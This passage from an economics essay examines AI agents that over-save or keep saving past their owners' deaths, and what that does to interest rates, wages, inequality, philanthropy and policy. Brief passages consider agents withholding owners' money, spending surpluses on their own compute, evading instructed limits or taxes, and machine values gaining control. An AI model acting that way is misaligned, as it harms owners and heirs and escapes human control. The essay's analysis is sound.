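Thellusson's fund stayed small because it grew by less than 1% a year, so it is weak evidence of how a fund with low costs and competent management would grow. Holdeen's trusts are a better guide, since they grew quickly until a court stopped them. But the court used a reasonableness test for charities. South Dakota has repealed its limits on both perpetuities and accumulation, so a private family trust there wouldn't face that test.

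## What happens to everyone else when some savers never die?

In the examples so far, the return stayed at 5% however much the woman's agent saved. But if millions of agents saved as hers does, their money would pay for more and more machines, buildings and software, and each addition would earn a little less than the one before. Falling returns would change wages, loan rates and pensions for people who have never used an AI agent.

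Economists usually approach this through an older question: what happens in a country where families last forever but some are more patient than others?

### Ramsey's two classes

Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) gave the first answer. A family whose discount rate is below the interest rate gains by waiting, so it saves, and its spending rises year after year. A family with a higher discount rate runs down its capital, then borrows, and its spending falls. These changes end only with "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level". By bliss, Ramsey meant having so much that more income would add nothing to a family's welfare.

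Ramsey argued only that this was the one possible resting point. Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved a version in which nobody reaches bliss and households can't borrow against their future wages. The most patient household ends up owning all the capital, the interest rate equals that household's discount rate, and everyone else lives on their wages.

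The interest rate can only settle at the discount rate of the most patient household. If it were higher, that household would keep saving and the extra capital would push the rate down; if it were lower, the household would spend some of its capital and the rate would rise. Every other household has a discount rate above this interest rate, so it spends its savings until it has none.

*On Ramsey's conjecture* (Mitra and Sorger, 2013) sets out the strong assumptions the proof needs: every household lives forever and correctly foresees all future wages and interest rates, firms compete, extra capital adds less and less to output, and one household is strictly more patient than all the others. The ban on borrowing protects the impatient households. Truman Bewley showed in 1982 that if they can borrow against their wages, they eventually pledge all their wages and have nothing left to spend.

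It is less certain that an economy would ever reach this state. In Mitra and Sorger's model, where time runs continuously as it did in Ramsey's, the most patient household owns everything after a finite time, from any starting point. In versions that move in yearly steps, other researchers have found economies that cycle or behave chaotically, and one in which the most patient household repeatedly runs out of capital.

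It would also take a long time. Suppose accounts like the woman's hold 1% of a country's capital and discount at 0.5%, while every family discounts at 2%, which is also the interest rate. With logarithmic utility, the accounts spend 0.5% of their wealth a year and grow by 1.5%. Even if the interest rate stayed at 2%, they would need about 260 years to grow to half the size of today's capital stock. In fact it would fall as they grew, which would slow them down. (These rates are for an economy that isn't growing. If incomes grew by 3% a year, each rate would be about three points higher, which matches the 5% return in the earlier examples.)

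### What ordinary lifespans prevent

Ramsey also worked out what would happen if people died and took no interest in their heirs. Each person would start work with nothing, save, and spend the savings on an annuity. Patient people would still save more than impatient ones, but no one could accumulate wealth for longer than a lifetime. The interest rate would depend on everyone's saving, not just that of the most patient.

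In 1985 the economist Olivier Blanchard built a model of such a country that economists still use. Everyone has the same constant death risk, λ, and the same discount rate, ρ. People buy fair annuities and leave no bequests. Each year, some people who have built up wealth die, and newborns with no wealth take their place. Total spending can stay level only if each survivor's spending grows, and people choose growing spending only when the interest rate is above their discount rate. The interest rate settles between ρ and ρ + λ. If ρ and λ are both 2%, that means between 2% and 4%.

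If we add a few accounts that never close and discount at 0.5%, they keep growing at any interest rate above 0.5%, so the economy can no longer settle at a rate between 2% and 4%. *Love thy children or money*, by Pestieau and Thibault, summarises the research on economies that mix mortal savers with undying families and reports that the patience of the most patient determines the long-run capital stock. Thibault's *Existence and specific characters of rentiers* adds that this holds "whatever their size", so a small group of undying savers has the same final effect on the interest rate as a large one, though it would take longer and each member would end up richer.

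Mortals still have some wealth in these models. Thibault distinguishes money people save for their own old age, which everyone holds, from money passed between generations, which only the most patient families have. If retirement saving alone pushed the interest rate below 0.5%, the undying accounts would not grow.

The theory is less clear about how an economy would reach its long-run state. Muller and Woodford (1988) showed in *Determinacy of equilibrium in stationary economies with both finite and infinite lived consumers* that the same tastes, technology and starting wealth can be consistent with many price paths. So forecasts of long-run interest rates are more secure than forecasts for any particular decade.

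Some evidence suggests that real economies contain both kinds of saver. In *The Savers-Spenders Theory of Fiscal Policy*, Mankiw (2000) argued that models in which everyone plans for their descendants and models in which nobody does both fit the facts badly, because wealth is too concentrated and too many households have almost none. An AI agent could move people from one group to the other without changing their preferences, since an agent that keeps saving after its owner's death has the same effect on the interest rate as a family that never dies out.

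### Who gains through prices

Suppose undying accounts bring the interest rate down from 2% to 0.5%. To see what this does to wages, let capital's share of income, α, be one third, and let capital wear out at a rate, d, of 5% a year. Firms add capital until the last unit earns just enough to cover interest and wear. With the standard Cobb-Douglas production function, in which output per worker is proportional to k^α, capital per worker, k, is then proportional to

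(r + d)^(−1/(1−α)) = (r + d)^(−1.5)

The cost of using capital, r + d, falls from 7% to 5.5%. Capital per worker therefore rises by a factor of (7/5.5)^1.5, or about 1.44. Wages are proportional to k^(1/3), so they rise by about 13%. For a worker who starts on $60,000, the figures are:

| Per worker, per year | Interest rate 2% | Interest rate 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Capital (total, not yearly) | $429,000 | $615,000 |
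| Output | $90,000 | $101,500 |
| Wage | $60,000 | $67,700 |
| Replacing worn-out capital | $21,400 | $30,800 |
| Income left for owners | $8,600 | $3,100 |
| Total consumption | $68,600 | $70,800 |

Workers gain $7,700 a year, although they have inherited nothing, because the money that the agents withheld from their owners has paid for machines that make workers more productive. Owners of capital lose $5,500 of income, even though they have 44% more capital.

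To lower the interest rate from 2% to 0.5%, a country would have to raise its saving from 24% to 30% of output. This follows from the formula Mankiw (2022) gives for the Solow model, a basic model of economic growth. Without growth in population or productivity, the interest rate is r = αd/s − d, where α is capital's share of income, d is the depreciation rate and s is the share of output that the country saves. Agents that manage a small part of a country's wealth would take generations to raise saving that much.

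Borrowers gain too. If interest rates fell from 2% to 0.5%, someone with a $300,000 loan would pay $1,500 a year in interest instead of $6,000. But land becomes more expensive as rates fall, because buyers will pay more for the same rent. A plot that yields $10,000 a year forever is worth $500,000 at 2% and $2 million at 0.5%. A young family buying a house would therefore spend part of what it saved on interest on the higher price of the land.

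Everyone pays taxes to cover government debt, but the interest goes entirely to the savers, as Mankiw points out in a passage that Interfluidity quotes. Taxpayers may therefore gain less than it seems from cheaper government borrowing.

The main losers are people who save for themselves. With a 2% annual risk of death, $1 million would buy a fair annuity of $40,000 a year when the interest rate is 2%, but only $25,000 when it is 0.5%. Young workers can make up for this out of higher wages, but people who have already retired can't. Over-patient agents could therefore reduce the income of retirees who never used one.

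### Agents that never spend

The account with a discount rate of 0.5% spends only a tenth of what it earns when the return is 5%. Once the whole economy's interest rate has fallen to 0.5%, the account spends everything it earns and stops growing. Its beneficiaries then receive the $3,100 per worker in the table. Mitra and Sorger proved that in economies with owners like this, however patient, no other plan could give people more consumption at some date without giving them less at another.

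An agent that never spends has no such stopping point. It keeps reinvesting as long as the interest rate is above zero, so it fails the transversality condition, the test described earlier for wealth left unspent forever. In a country without growth, such accounts would push the rate to zero.

When the return on capital after wear is zero, consumption is at its highest sustainable level. Economists call the amount of capital at that point the golden rule level. Macmillan's *The Golden Rule Level of Capital* explains that an extra machine raises consumption only if it adds more to output than it costs to replace its wear. Beyond the golden rule level, each extra machine costs more to maintain than it produces, so it lowers consumption.

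| Interest rate | Capital per worker | Wage | Owners' income after wear | Total consumption per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $615,000 | $67,700 | $3,100 | $70,800 |
| 0% | $710,000 | $71,000 | $0 | $71,000 |
| −1% | $992,000 | $79,400 | −$9,900 | $69,500 |
| −2% | $1,528,000 | $91,700 | −$30,600 | $61,100 |

Reinvestment alone can't take the economy below the second row, because accounts stop growing when they earn nothing. Going lower requires new money every year, which could happen if agents also held back part of each living worker's pay and nobody distributed the accounts when their owners died. At a return of −1%, workers would earn $79,400, but their agents would put $9,900 of it into accounts that were losing value, and people would consume less than at the golden rule. At −2%, they would consume less than they did before any agent began to over-save, despite earning 53%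 more.

If everyone has such an agent, nobody gains. A worker without one would still enjoy the higher wage, at everyone else's expense. Ray shows more generally, in *The Phelps-Koopmans Theorem and Potential Optimality*, that if capital remains above the golden rule forever, some other plan starting from the same capital provides at least as much consumption at every date and more at some. People could therefore consume part of the capital now without making later generations worse off.

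In a growing economy, the limit is the growth rate rather than zero. With 3% growth, a country over-saves if the interest rate stays below 3%, so the problem could arise while accounts still appeared to earn a decent return. One sign of over-saving, described in *Assessing Dynamic Efficiency*, is that an economy consistently invests more than it earns in profit. At −1% in the table, the country would invest $49,600 per worker and earn $39,700 in profit before wear.

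This is an extreme case, and land makes it less likely. At an interest rate of zero, a field that yields rent forever would have no finite price. Long before the rate fell that far, agents would bid up the price of land instead of buying machines that lost value. The people who sold them the land could then spend the money.

### If machines can do the work

Workers gain from other people's saving only because machines need workers. In their December 2025 essay, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel give the example of hammers. When there aren't enough hands to use them all, hammers lose value and hands become more valuable. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that strongly supports this view of the past, at least for the United States. As the rich accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose, which kept inequality from growing without limit.

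Trammell and Patel argue that advanced AI and robots will break this connection. If a robot can do any job, a worker can earn no more than the robot costs, and another million robots won't raise anyone's pay. The return on capital also stops falling, because the robots remain useful however many there are. In the simplest version, output is a fixed multiple of capital and the interest rate never changes.

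Small differences in spending then determine who eventually owns most of the capital. Suppose the return is 5%, most owners spend 4% of their wealth a year, and undying accounts spend 0.5%. The accounts grow 3.5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's wealth. If they start with 1% of all capital, they will own half of it after about 130 years and 90% after about 195. Here the accounts don't slow their own growth by driving down the interest rate, as they did in Ramsey's model.

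Drugeon and Wigniolle (2018), in *On a Simple Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting Agents*, proved that in an economy that uses only capital, one person's wealth grows fastest and everyone else's consumption eventually becomes negligible by comparison. They also found that a change in technology can alter who that person is. If one person is very patient about the distant future but easily tempted today, and another is less patient but harder to tempt, the first may save less than the second when returns are low and more when they are high. An AI agent that refused to release money on impulse would remove the temptation, so it could also change whose wealth grows fastest.

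Trammell and Patel expect the future to belong to those who start richest, save most, take close to the amount of risk that maximises long-run growth, and commit themselves and their heirs to keep doing so. Starting wealth is very unequal. According to their essay, the wealthiest 1% of Americans own 54% of the public shares that households hold, and the poorer half own 1%. Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, they suggest that income inequality might settle at a Gini coefficient of, say, 0.95. The coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 1, when one person has it all, and the highest recorded for any country is 0.63.

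They also think the rich will earn better returns. Private companies, which small investors can rarely buy into, held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. The essay acknowledges that AI could reverse this by making it easier to pool small savings, so this part of the argument is less certain than the arithmetic of saving.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar argument years earlier, but about values rather than families. People with some values, such as a wish to benefit the distant future, have reason to invest almost everything, while others have reason to spend now. If today's resources simply produced tomorrow's, the share held by people with patient values would grow until it was nearly everything. Christiano pointed out that the world has not worked this way. He thought this was mainly because the most important resource is people, and nobody can own the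 next generation or decide what it will want. Machines can be owned, so machine intelligence might bring the world much closer to the simple model.

That explanation fits the woman's account well, because her instruction to save for the long run expresses a value, backed by money, that no living person needs to share. Christiano considered the argument plausible but far from certain, and worried that machines' values might be the ones to gain control. A commenter on the essay by Trammell and Patel made the point more strongly, suggesting that AI systems might understand new kinds of capital so much better than their human owners that the human share would fall to roughly zero.

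The expectation of such a future could itself cause over-saving. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that believe AI will replace all human labour, and that each household's share of the AI workforce will depend on its wealth when that happens. Because every household saves more, none gains a larger share, and they all consume less in the meantime. Yearly interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition, even though the extra capital earns less in production. These figures depend on the assumption that wealth at one moment decides who controls AI labour. Still, the model shows how agents could leave their owners worse off as a group even if each agent did its job well.

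### Would labour's share really fall to nothing?

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, replies that easy substitution between machines and workers isn't enough to drive labour's share of income to zero. Capital's share could rise from about 30% to 70% and stay there. Labour's share reaches zero only if people keep no advantage in any task, or if capital grows without limit relative to the workforce. The second condition requires capital's return to stay above the sum of depreciation and the return savers require, however much capital accumulates.

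Albrecht thinks rapid progress makes it harder for capital to keep accumulating, because it makes last year's machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3% for waiting, new capital must earn more than 33% a year for accumulation to continue. Scarce land or energy could eventually bring the return below that level.

Savers who never die weaken this objection only slightly, because depreciation matters far more here than patience. An account with a discount rate of 0.5% would accept a return of 30.5% before depreciation, and even an agent that never spent would need more than 30%. Trammell and Patel expect returns in a fully automated economy to be many times higher than 5%, which might be enough, but neither side can measure what the trillionth robot would earn.

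Albrecht is probably right that the essay moves too quickly from a rising capital share to one of 100%. But he focuses on how much of the country's income goes to capital and says little about who owns that capital. If capital's share stopped at 70%, the most patient owners could still end up with nearly all of that 70%. Trammell and Patel accept that wages might be very high in absolute terms even when labour's share is tiny. A worker in such a country could be much richer than today and still own almost none of its capital.

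### Taxes, shocks, theft and spendthrift heirs

All these results assume that patient savers keep what they save. In an economy that still needs workers, the perpetual accounts grow only 1.5 percentage points a year faster than the wealth of families that discount the future at 2%, so a fairly small yearly loss would stop the accounts from taking over.

Heirs are the most familiar cause of such losses. Suppose control of each account passes to a new person every 30 years, and half of these people spend everything. The accounts as a group would then lose about 2.3% a year, more than their whole advantage, and the interest rate would never fall to 0.5%. In the fully automated economy, their advantage would shrink from 3.5 points a year to 1.2. Trammell and Patel add that an heir who wasted a fortune in such an economy could almost never rebuild it, since there would be no well-paid work, so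 they expect rich families to try hard to bind their descendants. Degan and Thibault (2016), in *Dynastic Accumulation of Wealth*, attribute the survival of family fortunes more to a "hunger for accumulation" and a willingness to make an effort than to initial wealth or passing shocks. An AI agent could supply that hunger and effort for a family that lacked them.

Theft has much the same effect if the thief spends the money. If criminals took 1% of the accounts' wealth each year, the accounts would lose two-thirds of their 1.5-point advantage. But if the stolen money went to another agent that also never spent it, the country's saving would not change.

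Shocks can help or hurt patient savers. A war that destroyed half of everyone's capital would leave ownership shares unchanged but raise the interest rate and lower wages. A revolution or a crash that mainly hit the largest fortunes would set patient savers back by generations. The risk of disaster can also help them. Marginal Revolution points out that investors demand higher returns when catastrophe is possible, so long-term savers' money compounds faster if the world survives. It also notes that a fund can become enormous in money terms and remain a small part of the economy if the economy grows as fast as the fund.

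Albrecht points out that savers who can stop saving pass a capital tax on to workers through lower wages. If the government took half of all income from capital, undying savers with a discount rate of 0.5% would hold capital only if it earned at least 1% before tax. In the earlier example, wages would then rise by 8% instead of 13%, so a worker would earn $2,900 a year less than without the tax. But the tax would also raise $2,700 per worker. If the government gave that money to workers, they would be only about $200 a year worse off.

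An annual tax of 1.5% on the wealth in the accounts alone would cancel their advantage over families that discount at 2%, and the interest rate would stay at 2%. Workers would lose the entire 13% wage gain, and mortal savers would keep their better annuities. If a perpetual trust held the accounts, an inheritance tax might not apply to them after the founder's death. In a model where some people value wealth for its own sake, Pestieau and Thibault found that an estate tax hurts the wealthy but favours the very wealthiest.

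## Should saving past a lifetime be limited, and how?

A tax or legal limit on undying accounts would also affect people who deliberately set money aside for centuries because they think this does the most good. Whether governments should limit such saving depends partly on whether those people are right.

### The case for waiting

Most people would rather have a benefit soon than late, and they care more about themselves than about their descendants, so anyone willing to wait can earn extra interest. Trammell explained how a donor could use this in an interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to...*. Suppose an investment earns 6% a year, while the cost of doing someone the same amount of good rises 4% a year because people are getting richer. The other 2 percentage points are a reward for waiting. A donor who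 cares as much about future people as about people today can collect that reward every year by investing instead of giving.

A fund that earned 4.4% a year for 279 years would grow to about 165,000 times its original size, while people whose incomes grew by 2% a year would be about 250 times richer. Trammell calculated that giving the fund to ordinary investors in rich countries at that point would do more good than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today. He doesn't recommend such a gift, but the calculation shows how strong compounding is, provided that extra money still does very rich people a little good.

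Other donors strengthen the case. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models donors who pay for the same cause but differ in patience. Suppose two donors each have $1 million, their discount rates are 2% and 0.5%, and both commit to a plan at the start. With logarithmic utility, the impatient donor pays for everything at first and the patient donor pays for everything later. Total spending can't jump at the handover, because one of them could then do better by moving a dollar from one side of it to the other. If the handover comes after T years, this condition gives

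e^(−0.02T) = 0.005/(0.005 + 0.02) = 0.2

so T is about 80 years. The impatient donor starts by spending $25,000 a year, though she would have spent $20,000 if she had been the only donor. She can hurry because someone else will pay for the later years, which is part of what Trammell calls her "first-mover advantage". The patient donor spends nothing for 80 years and then has about $56 million, at a 5% return. Trammell finds that a patient donor gains most from waiting when she starts with a small share of the money, since the others are then already spending plenty in the early years.

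These donors have a purpose and will eventually spend money on it, so the argument doesn't support an agent that saves only because nobody told it when to stop.

### What waiting costs

Waiting helps only if the fund grows faster than the cost of doing good. *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* reports that global shares have returned 5.2% a year after inflation over 125 years, while incomes near the bottom of the world distribution have grown 2.62% a year over 35 years. With logarithmic utility, each year of waiting lets the fund do about 2.5% more good. But GiveWell, a charity evaluator, sometimes assumes that the value of extra money falls faster as people get richer (γ = 1.59 in the earlier notation), which reduces the yearly gain to about 1%.

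A fund can easily lose that much. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tentatively put the risk of a fund drifting from its purpose or being seized at 0.5% a year. That estimate was for institutions with clear aims that their founders meant to last. At that rate, a fund has a one-in-four chance of surviving 279 years intact. Trammell accepted that his argument for enriching future investors fails if the risk exceeds the reward for patience. The risk may also rise as a fund grows. As he recalled, Islamic charitable endowments called waqfs once held between a tenth and a third of some Middle Eastern economies, but were eventually lost to expropriation and the First World War.

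While money is being saved, people who need it now go without. Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, imagines a donor with $10 billion. At $5,500 per life, the donor could save about 1.8 million lives today. If the donor instead invested the money at 7% a year for a century, it would grow to $8.68 trillion. But if the poorest countries were by then as rich as the United States is now, saving a life might cost $7.5 million, and the fund would save only about 1.2 million lives.

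This result depends heavily on the rate of return. Waiting would save slightly more lives than giving now at 7.5%, but it would save only about 210,000 lives at the historical 5.2%. Poor countries might also grow more slowly than Bouchard assumes, which would strengthen the case for waiting.

Bouchard also argues that poor people could invest the donation themselves if they thought growth was worth more to them than food or medicine. Trammell replies that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, which can mean being "more patient than they prefer". He adds that his argument never implied that a century was the right time to wait. His reply is persuasive about descendants, who have no say in what their grandparents spend, but it is weaker about the recipients themselves. A mother who buys medicine instead of shares may be doing so because she needs it now, not because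 she is impatient. Trammell also accepts that his 279-year result doesn't hold for people who think that helping the worst-off matters more.

Rapid progress in AI makes the timing harder to judge. In 2020 Trammell thought that donors should spend a lot right away if transformative AI was coming soon. By contrast, the philosopher Will MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* that donors should save most of their money until AI is rapidly improving itself, because investments might return 10 to 100 times their value and AI workers could then put the money to use. Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, replies that many other donors already own AI shares. If a donor's $1 billion grows tenfold, those donors' shares will too, so the donor's portion of all giving won't increase. Humans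 may also have lost much of their influence by then. MacAskill suggests that a large donor give perhaps 5% of the budget before the end of 2029, while Carol N suggests 30% to 50%.

These objections show that saving for a distant purpose is a gamble and should be someone's deliberate choice, but not that it is always wrong.

### If an AI spends the money on itself

An AI agent might also use the surplus for its own ends, for example by buying computing power for projects that no human wanted. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, include the value of such spending in their measure of total welfare:

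W = ∫₀^∞ e^(−rt) × [U(C) + φ × V(X)] dt

Here C is what humans consume, X is the resources that AI agents use up without serving human aims, and φ is how much the agents' use of them counts. (They write φ as λ, but λ already stands for death risk here.) If φ is 0, which they call the parasite view, the agents' spending is pure waste. If φ is 1, the successor view, AI systems are humanity's descendants and the spending is their inheritance. It could then be acceptable for human consumption to fall even to zero if the agents gained enough.

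Most of the woman's surplus would add nothing to the AI term in this formula, even if φ were 1, because her agent reinvests the money and no machine consumes it either.

Catalini and colleagues treat φ as a choice for society, but it is partly a question of fact. If an AI system has no experiences, deciding to count its spending won't make that spending good for it. If some AI systems do have experiences that matter, people could provide for them openly. Having such experiences wouldn't entitle an agent to keep its owner's money, just as a thief's enjoyment doesn't entitle him to what he stole.

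### An end date or a target balance

Rules that protect an owner from her agent can be defaults, which she is free to change. Preventing a few accounts from outgrowing everyone else's requires rules that apply even to people who sincerely want to save forever, so those rules need a stronger justification.

The cheapest default is a line in the agent's instructions. Suppose the woman, at 65, tells her agent to spend everything by the time she is 100. With N years left, an agent with logarithmic utility and a discount rate of δ should spend a share

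m = δ/(1 − e^(−δN))

of her savings that year. If δ is 0.5%, the first withdrawal rises from 0.5% of her savings to 3.1%. At the death rates used earlier for American annuity buyers, she can expect to consume 62% of her money instead of 10%. Her own best plan would give her 79%.

She has a one-in-twenty chance of outliving the money. A fair annuity paying $50,000 a year from age 100 would protect her. Assuming a 5% return and ignoring the insurer's expenses, it would cost only about $1,000 at 65, because so few buyers would live to collect.

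She could instead tell the agent to hold a target balance of $1 million and pay her everything above that. She would get the full 5% return each year, and her heirs would get the $1 million when she dies. With a constant death risk of 2%, the earlier share formula, m/(m + λ), gives 5/(5 + 2), so she can expect to consume 71%.

Neither instruction reduces saving that she wants. But the wording matters, because an agent told to maximise her balance on her hundredth birthday would give her nothing before then. An agent could also get around the limit by moving the money to another account, or a new model might never receive the instruction. The brokerage should therefore record the date or target too.

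In *Organizational Lifespan as Commitment*, Jaag (2026) works out when a charitable foundation needs a fixed end date. If later managers share the founder's aims, letting them decide when to close is at least as good as fixing a date, since they can respond to events. An end date helps when managers gain from keeping the foundation open. Suppose another year would do $3,000 of harm to the foundation's purpose but give the managers $5,000 in private benefits. They would keep it open unless the founder had fixed an end date. A company that earns $5,000 a year from managing a dead woman's $2 million has the same incentive to continue.

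Jaag also finds a case for perpetual foundations. If managers think there is a 40% chance that a later board will close the organisation, they put only 60% as much effort into building it up. That can be a good reason to promise a research institute a long life, but it doesn't apply to a brokerage account, which has no staff to motivate.

### Annuities as the default

A brokerage could put half of each retiree's savings into an annuity unless she objected. For a retiree with $1 million, a 5% return and a 2% annual risk of death, the annuity would pay $35,000 a year. Even if her agent was too patient and released only 0.5% of the other half each year, she would get $37,500 in the first year, close to the $40,000 she would have chosen. Over her lifetime, she could expect to consume 60% of her wealth.

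Part of the surplus would go to the woman and part to other annuity holders who outlived her. Her daughter would inherit less. The woman would also have less reason to save for a very long life. Because annuities are a poor choice for many households, the brokerage would need to ask about her health and heirs first. As before, the insurer would have to pay her directly.

### A minimum spending rate

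A spending floor works even if the agent has the wrong discount rate. In the main worked example, an agent that releases 0.5% a year lets its owner consume 20% of her wealth before she dies. A floor of 4% a year raises that share to 4/(4 + 2), or 67%, the same as under her own plan.

A single spending floor can't suit everyone. At the death rates for annuity buyers, an 85-year-old with no heirs should spend about 15% of her savings a year, so a 4% floor would still be far too low. A floor that rose with age would do better. For an owner who wanted to leave most of her money to her daughter, even 4% might be too high, so she should be able to lower the floor.

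Trammell considers a compulsory version for a fully automated economy. If the government confiscated whatever people failed to spend, the rule would amount to a 100% tax on saving above a certain level. A 4% floor would remove the 3.5-point advantage in yearly growth that undying accounts had in the earlier example. It would also slow the economy's growth, which under full automation depends on how much people save.

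People could evade a compulsory floor on spending by labelling investments as spending. Trammell gives the example of paying for research and development, and a rich family could also buy paintings or land. A floor on what an agent releases to its owner is easier to enforce, because the brokerage only has to check that the money reached her. She could still choose to save it.

### Why the 5% rule for foundations may lose its force

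US private foundations must already pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year. In an example from the Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout*, a foundation with $1 million deducts 1.5% for cash it needs, takes 5% of the remaining $985,000, and subtracts $1,000 of tax already paid. It must then distribute $48,250, or 4.825% of the $1 million. According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation that distributes too little owes a 30% tax on the shortfall, then a further 100% if it doesn't correct it within 90 days of a notice.

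Trammell expects the rule to become "close to meaningless" if full automation makes returns many times higher than 5%. The next table shows why. Its last column uses the earlier spending formula for a person with a 2% discount rate, a 2% death risk and a fairly strong dislike of uneven spending (γ = 2).

| Yearly return | Share of its return a foundation must pay out | Its size after 20 years | Spending rate of an ordinary saver |
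|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | Same as at the start | 4.5% |
| 10% | 50% | 2.7 times | 7% |
| 30% | 17% | 87 times | 17% |

At a 5% return, the foundation spends slightly faster than the ordinary saver, so it slowly shrinks by comparison. At 30%, it grows 12 percentage points a year faster and doubles its relative size about every six years. If people had logarithmic utility, they would spend 4% whatever the return, and the rule would still make foundations shrink relative to other savers. Trammell's conclusion therefore holds only if people spend a larger share of their wealth when returns rise. They probably would, since most people seem to dislike uneven spending more than logarithmic utility implies. Legislators could link the minimum spending rate to each foundation's average return over several years.

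The required payments go to charities and the people they serve, but not all of the money is grants. Some administrative costs, asset purchases and investments that serve the foundation's mission also count, according to *Private Foundation* (Chen and O'Rourke, 2026). A founder can avoid the rule by using a donor-advised fund, an account at a sponsoring charity from which the donor recommends grants. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* says these funds have no annual minimum payout, and their managers earn fees on money that stays invested. Tax law also encourages delay. *The Quick (Spending) and the Dead*, an essay in the *Vanderbilt Law Review*, argues that charitable tax subsidies become more valuable the longer the money goes unspent.

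A payout rule does hurt patient donors by making them spend sooner than they want. In the earlier example of two donors, a 5% minimum would make the patient one spend $50,000 in the first year. Even the impatient donor would choose to spend only $40,000 a year from both funds together. A government that values very long projects could exempt a few of them for a fixed period. US foundations can already set money aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects.

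### Limits on accumulation in trusts

A legislature could bring back limits like those in Britain's Accumulations Act of 1800. Suppose the woman's $2 million trust earns 5% a year and pays her family 0.5%. If the law required it to distribute its whole return after 21 years, the fund would stop growing at about $5 million, and the family's yearly income would rise from about $25,000 to $250,000. The money would then be saved only if living family members chose to save it. The $5 million would remain in the trust until the trust ended under its own terms or a separate time limit.

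The legal definition of income would matter. Trust law has traditionally counted dividends, interest and rent as income, but not a rise in share prices. A trustee, or an AI advising one, could therefore buy shares that pay no dividends and have almost no income to distribute. A limit on total return would prevent this. A national rule would work better than a state one, because founders could move their trusts to a state without limits, as many did after states began to repeal the rule against perpetuities.

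### Taxing what is left at death

An inheritance tax gives part of the surplus to the government. Trammell favours taxing large inheritances and subsidising small ones, because about half of the money people leave is accidental. Someone who saves in case she lives to 100 has the same reason to save whether her daughter or the government gets what is left, so a tax on that money should reduce saving by less than a tax on what people spend or own during their lives.

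In the earlier model, the tax doesn't change even deliberate saving. If the government takes a share τ of the woman's bequest, the value she puts on it changes from b × ln(W) to

b × ln((1 − τ)W) = b × ln(1 − τ) + b × ln(W)

The first part is a loss she can't change by saving more or less, so her best spending rate stays the same. Real people may respond differently. A mother determined to leave her daughter $200,000 after a 40% tax has to save about $333,000, while another might decide the bequest is no longer worth the sacrifice.

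When an agent does the saving, the same lack of response becomes a weakness. An agent that ignores both its owner's death and the tax will go on withholding her money. The tax then only changes who gets the money after she dies. With a 40% tax and no exemption, the expected shares in the main worked example are:

| | Her own plan | The agent's plan |
|---|---|---|
| She consumes | 67% | 20% |
| Government receives | 13% | 32% |
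| Heirs receive | 20% | 48% |

The government gets more than twice as much because of the agent's mistake, so it would have little financial reason to correct the mistake. An agent that did take the tax into account might be worse. If its goal were to maximise what the heirs received, it would look for ways to avoid the tax, such as a perpetual trust, where no death would trigger it. Legislators could close that loophole by taxing the trust as if its owner died every 30 years. A 40% charge at that interval costs about 1.7% a year, so it would have much the same effect as the 1.5% wealth tax described earlier.

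Capital can also move abroad to avoid taxes on long-lived funds. Trammell notes that an investor who puts all new money into a low-tax country needs around a decade to hold twice as much there as in the high-tax one at a 5% return, but no more than a year at a 100% return. High returns could therefore make such taxes harder to collect just as governments came to need them more.

### Letting living beneficiaries change the plan

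After the woman's death, her daughter can judge whether the instructions still make sense. A law that let living beneficiaries change or end a trust would give them the surplus directly. They would probably save less than the trust did, though some might invest the money for their own children. Founders who disliked this might spend more themselves or give to charity instead.

The daughter's interests can conflict with those of children not yet born. Suppose she is entitled to all the trust's income for life and her children will get the capital. If the $2 million earns 5% a year and her risk of dying is 2% a year, her share under the formula is 5/(5 + 2), or 71%. A court that ended the trust could give her about $1.43 million and keep the other $570,000 for the next generation. The court might refuse to end the trust if she had a serious gambling problem, or if a disabled grandchild depended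 on the fund.

A founder could try to block such changes by naming a beneficiary who can't consent, such as a distant descendant or an AI companion. English courts can already consent on behalf of unborn beneficiaries, and legislators could extend that power to trusts with no human beneficiary. Beneficiaries also need to know that the money exists. The law could require a brokerage to look for them when it learns that an account's owner has died, and to stop reinvesting unless one of them renews the agent's authority every few years.
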